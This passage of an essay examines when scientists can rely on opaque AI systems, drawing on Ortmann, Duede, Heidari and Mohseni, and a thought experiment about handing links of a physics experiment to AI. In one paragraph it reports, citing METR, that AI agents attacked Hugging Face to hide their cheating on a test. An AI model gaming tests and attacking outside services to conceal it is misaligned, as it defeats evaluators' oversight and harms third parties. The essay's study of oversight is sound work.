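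Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can say exactly how it reaches a prediction, but biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. Ortmann concludes that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it, provided that trustworthy researchers have properly carried out compelling tests of how reliable it is for a given use. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge, even though they are opaque, if the scientific community integrates them properly into its work.

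Human experts aren't transparent either. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to one another, and that people can be opaque even to themselves. A radiologist may not be able to say what made a shadow on a scan look wrong. In some ways an AI system is easier to examine, because a hospital can test it more than any radiologist would tolerate. The hospital can give it 10,000 old scans overnight and then change one detail at a time to see how its output differs.

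In Ortmann's view, people no longer have to do the system's work, but some of them must still be able to test it.

### What a good record leaves out

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on AI. He doubts that a good record is enough to justify it, partly because researchers usually test a model on data similar to its training data. Models that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in the real world, which often contains many kinds of rare case.

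For example, suppose a system fails only on one kind of case, which turns up once in 10,000. If researchers test it on 1,000 cases chosen at random, there is a 90 percent chance that the test includes no cases of this kind and the system gets a perfect score. It will still fail about 100 times in its first million cases. That may not matter for sorting photographs of galaxies, but it would matter a great deal if each failure could crash an aircraft.

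Scientists have other reasons to rely on their instruments. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could fully explain how the lenses worked. He could rely on them because a physical process connected the object to the image and worked the same way each time. Scientists can rely on a computer simulation because they know which equations it solves and why the method works. According to Duede, neither reason applies to a trained model, because it computes its answer from patterns in data and nobody can state the general rules it follows.

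Duede thinks AI also differs from a human expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may accept the theorem because its author has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. This is reasonable only because somebody can assess the proof. If an AI system has reasons for its answers but nobody can assess them, its reputation lacks that support. Duede concludes that relying on AI needs a justification of its own, which might come from experiments on the models.

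His argument is about models that classify and predict. Newer systems can also write out their reasons, and mathematicians could assess the proof about unit distances without knowing how OpenAI's model had found it. The objection still applies when a system gives only an answer, or when its stated reasons are not enough to justify that answer.

AlphaFold is also an unusually favourable example for Ortmann. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, classes it as a tool that people designed for one well-defined problem, and contrasts it with general-purpose systems that explore open problems with little guidance. In one of his examples, Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. Biologists can check AlphaFold's prediction by measuring the protein, but there may be no such answer to check a system's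 new theory against.

### Instrument or authority

*Foundation models for research* (2025) treats AI as an instrument. It proposes that scientists rely on AI but reserve trust for people and the organisations they work in, so that it is always clear who is responsible. This helps to assign blame, but a company can accept full responsibility for a result that none of its staff can explain.

Other philosophers treat some AI systems as authorities. Rico Hauswald argues that an authority must be better placed than others to provide reliable knowledge, but needn't have beliefs or be able to discuss its reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on this view to argue that some AI systems already qualify. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object that expertise requires understanding, which they think AI lacks, though they allow that a person and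 an AI system together could be an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a related objection. They say that AI can have authority without being an expert, and that something could be both an instrument and an expert.

When to overrule an AI system matters more to an overseer than what we call it. Suppose a doctor reads 80 percent of scans correctly and an AI system 95 percent, their mistakes are unrelated, and each scan shows either a tumour or no tumour. They will disagree about 23 percent of scans, and the system will be right in 83 percent of those disagreements. A doctor who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would reduce the hospital's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent. This loss of accuracy is the main argument for setting aside one's own reasons and accepting a better authority's conclusion.

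Lange thinks people should keep their own reasons and weigh the system's answer alongside them. In practice, he would have the doctor accept the answer unless at least one of these is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There are signs that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
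- The doctor has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as an old operation that left a scar.

These exceptions seem sensible, but someone has to recognise when they apply. A doctor who has stopped reading scans may not know that a scar can look like a tumour. Lange argues that his approach helps people keep their skills because they stay involved. But the benefit comes in later cases, and a busy hospital might not want to spend staff time on it when the system is nearly always right.

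### Replacing the links in Hardwig's chain

In the version of the chain based on the charm experiment, A tests the camera, B counts the photons, and C concludes from A's result that the pictures show real decays. D works out how often photons produce charm, and E reads the paper.

Suppose an AI system takes A's place and wrongly reports that the camera is sharp enough. C might notice that the tracks look odd, because C knows roughly how far such particles should travel. A technician could then photograph a grid with lines a known distance apart. If the lines blurred, the team would know the fault was at A's link. They might never learn why the system made the mistake, but they could measure the sharpness themselves and correct the result. Ortmann's account fits this case well.

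Now suppose thirty years pass. The people who knew how to test cameras have retired, and the laboratory hasn't replaced them because the system did the job. The system may be as accurate as before, and C can still notice that something is odd, but nobody can tell whether the camera, the system or C's own expectation is at fault.

Finally, suppose AI systems replace A, B, C and D, leaving E as the only person. Even when the others were people, E had no direct evidence for the result. As Kubsch explains, people can check a claim without knowing the answer, but they need some knowledge to compare it with. E can therefore notice a mistake only if the result conflicts with something E knows or leads to a prediction that fails. E can ask the systems for explanations but can't judge whether the explanations are right.

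| Who does the work | Who could notice an error | Who could find its source | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Any of them, or outside physicists | The person at the faulty link, once others ask | That person, or a colleague with the same skill |
| AI at A, and people can still test cameras | C, D or outside physicists | The team can trace it to A's link | People who redo the test |
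| AI at A, and nobody else can test cameras | C, D or outside physicists | Perhaps an AI system | Perhaps an AI system |
| AI at A, B, C and D | E, if a consequence is plainly false | Perhaps an AI system | Perhaps an AI system, though E can stop using the result |

Physicists could defend even the last arrangement by testing the whole chain on particles whose properties they already know. If it kept getting the right answers, they would have good evidence that it works for similar measurements, but much weaker evidence that it works for a new kind of particle. They would also need to have established the known answers in some other way. Ortmann's condition, that trustworthy researchers have tested the system adequately, gets harder to meet as fewer people can do any of the work.

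### Heidari and Mohseni's test

Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann directly. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but hold that science also aims at understanding. A human A would still understand cameras, whereas an AI system whose work nobody understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding. They propose a test with two parts for deciding whether to delegate a research task to AI:

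- The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- Accountable people must continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The understanding requirement applies to the community, so C doesn't need to know anything about cameras if enough other people do. The chain with one AI link meets the requirement as long as people can still test the camera. It fails once they can't, even if the system never makes a mistake. Heidari and Mohseni differ most clearly from Ortmann on this last point.

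They would let AI do many tasks, including generating hypotheses, checking that results can be reproduced and fixing routine bugs. Because nobody can see how a researcher used AI in private, they would rather test whether the researcher can answer for the work without it, for example in an oral exam or a reply to reviewers.

They also distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified if it has passed checks that the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof checking. It is understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. On their view, a verified finding is only potential progress in understanding until people can do this, although they can use it in the meantime. To manage the gap, they propose four rules:

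- A paper reporting a result found by AI says whether any person can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- This work starts with findings that would be costly or hard to reverse if they failed, that many other findings depend on, or that bear on human goals.

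Many of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 had not even reached the verified stage. When OpenAI withdrew three of them, the rule about dependence might have helped readers see at once which other results were in doubt.

The labels could still leave out a lot. The classification of finite simple groups counts as understood under this definition, although very few people understand its proof. Reporting roughly how many people can explain a result, and whether any of them are early in their careers, would be more informative. Authors may also overstate their own understanding, but Heidari and Mohseni point out that others can catch a false claim by asking questions.

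### If the AI were reliable and aligned

Some reasons for keeping people who understand a subject depend on AI making mistakes. For example, a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature, and a check cited by Kubsch found that 44.5 percent of their references were made up. Better systems might make such errors very rare.

Heidari and Mohseni already suppose that AI outperforms people at science, but they make no assumption about whether it is aligned with human ends. One of their reasons for keeping human understanding is that people need it to notice and correct failures. This reason applies even to a reliable and aligned system, as long as nobody can independently confirm that it is reliable and aligned.

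Testing is less dependable for an AI agent than for a program like AlphaFold, because AlphaFold has no aims that could lead it to behave differently in a test. By METR's account, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to help disguise their cheating on a test. A good score from such agents would be poor evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Someone would need to understand enough of what they did to tell whether they had succeeded honestly.

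Heidari and Mohseni accept that the need to correct failures would count for less if people could confirm that AI was reliable and aligned. They think two other reasons would remain as strong: understanding is valuable in itself, and a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting.

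The comparison is convincing about who should choose the goals but less so about how much people must understand, since voters already decide on health policy without knowing how vaccines work. They rely on human experts, but a reliable and aligned AI system could presumably advise them just as honestly. A more practical reason for people to keep some skill is that they might lose access to the system, for instance if its owner went out of business.

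The main argument for human understanding in oversight is that nobody can yet confirm that very capable AI is reliable and aligned. That could change, but people would have to understand a great deal about the systems to know that it had.

### Could an AI system be a member of the community?

If AI systems can propose, explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps we should count them as members of the scientific community. Their understanding would then be part of the community's, and the chain with four AI links would have no gap.

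Heidari and Mohseni reply that science aims at human understanding whether or not AI systems are members of the community, because understanding serves human ends only when people have it. This partly repeats the view under dispute, and someone who cared only about cures and correct theorems could reject it. They add that today's AI systems can't be members in the usual sense, since they have no reputation at stake and the community can't punish them as it punishes people, though their developers can be held to account. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, also argues that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and adds that research done entirely by people leaves some uncertainty too.

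Heidari and Mohseni allow that this could change, because communities decide whom to admit and have changed their minds before. Even if communities admitted AI systems, Heidari and Mohseni would want human checks on those systems until people could confirm their reliability and aims without relying on AI.

If the system at C's link could teach E enough to judge the pictures, a person would again understand that link, and E might be able to find a mistake there. Calling the system a member would not help E do that. Heidari and Mohseni's test allows for such teaching, since they accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. An overseer therefore has more reason to care whether AI systems can teach what they understand than whether they count as colleagues.

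### Skills that disappeared before AI

Another objection is that scientists have always lost understanding as their tools improved, and they seem to have coped. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people relied on something they did not understand, other people usually still understood it. They add that earlier tools took over particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including judging them. They accept that understanding is a matter of degree, and ask whether a practice leaves the community more or less able to explain and contest what it relies on.

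Jeannot describes how that ability could fade without anyone intending it. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may sensibly hire fewer students and buy more computing. Its output rises at first, but years later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few who know enough to correct the AI systems. Each university might make this choice while assuming that others are still training people.

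This prediction could be wrong, because AI might make science so productive that universities want more scientists, or make difficult subjects easier to learn. Funders could watch for the problem by counting the people in each field who can still do its main tasks without AI.

### Lithium and the cost of waiting

Doctors use some treatments that nobody fully understands. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a complete explanation of why it works, and they used general anaesthetics for more than a century without one. If patients can rely on lithium because trials show that it helps, perhaps they could rely on an AI system's treatment for the same reason.

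Heidari and Mohseni agree. They would label any treatment that had passed clinical trials as verified but not yet understood, and let doctors use it while researchers tried to explain it.

Treatment with lithium is like the chain with one opaque link. Doctors don't fully know how lithium acts on the brain, but they know what dose to give, they test patients' blood because slightly too much is poisonous, and they can recognise the signs of poisoning. People also designed the trials and can say what would count against the results. If AI systems had invented the drug, run the trials, analysed the data and monitored the patients, doctors would have far less knowledge to rely on when a patient became ill.

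The most serious objection to insisting on human understanding is that people could die as a result. If AI working alone could find a cure five years sooner, many patients would die while researchers tried to keep up. Letting doctors use treatments before anyone can explain them would prevent many of these deaths, but not all, because the research itself would still go faster without people. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works could have been used to find another one.

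In emergencies, they would let researchers skip the work of understanding and hand investigation and interpretation entirely to AI. They would allow this only if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, made the decision democratically. Researchers would have to disclose what they had done and later give priority to explaining the results. People would still decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

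This seems a reasonable compromise, though a democratic decision could take weeks, and patients in an epidemic can't wait that long. A legislature could avoid the delay by deciding in advance what counts as an emergency and when the exception ends. Without an end date, a laboratory might keep working this way after the emergency ends, and by then it might have lost the people who could explain the results.
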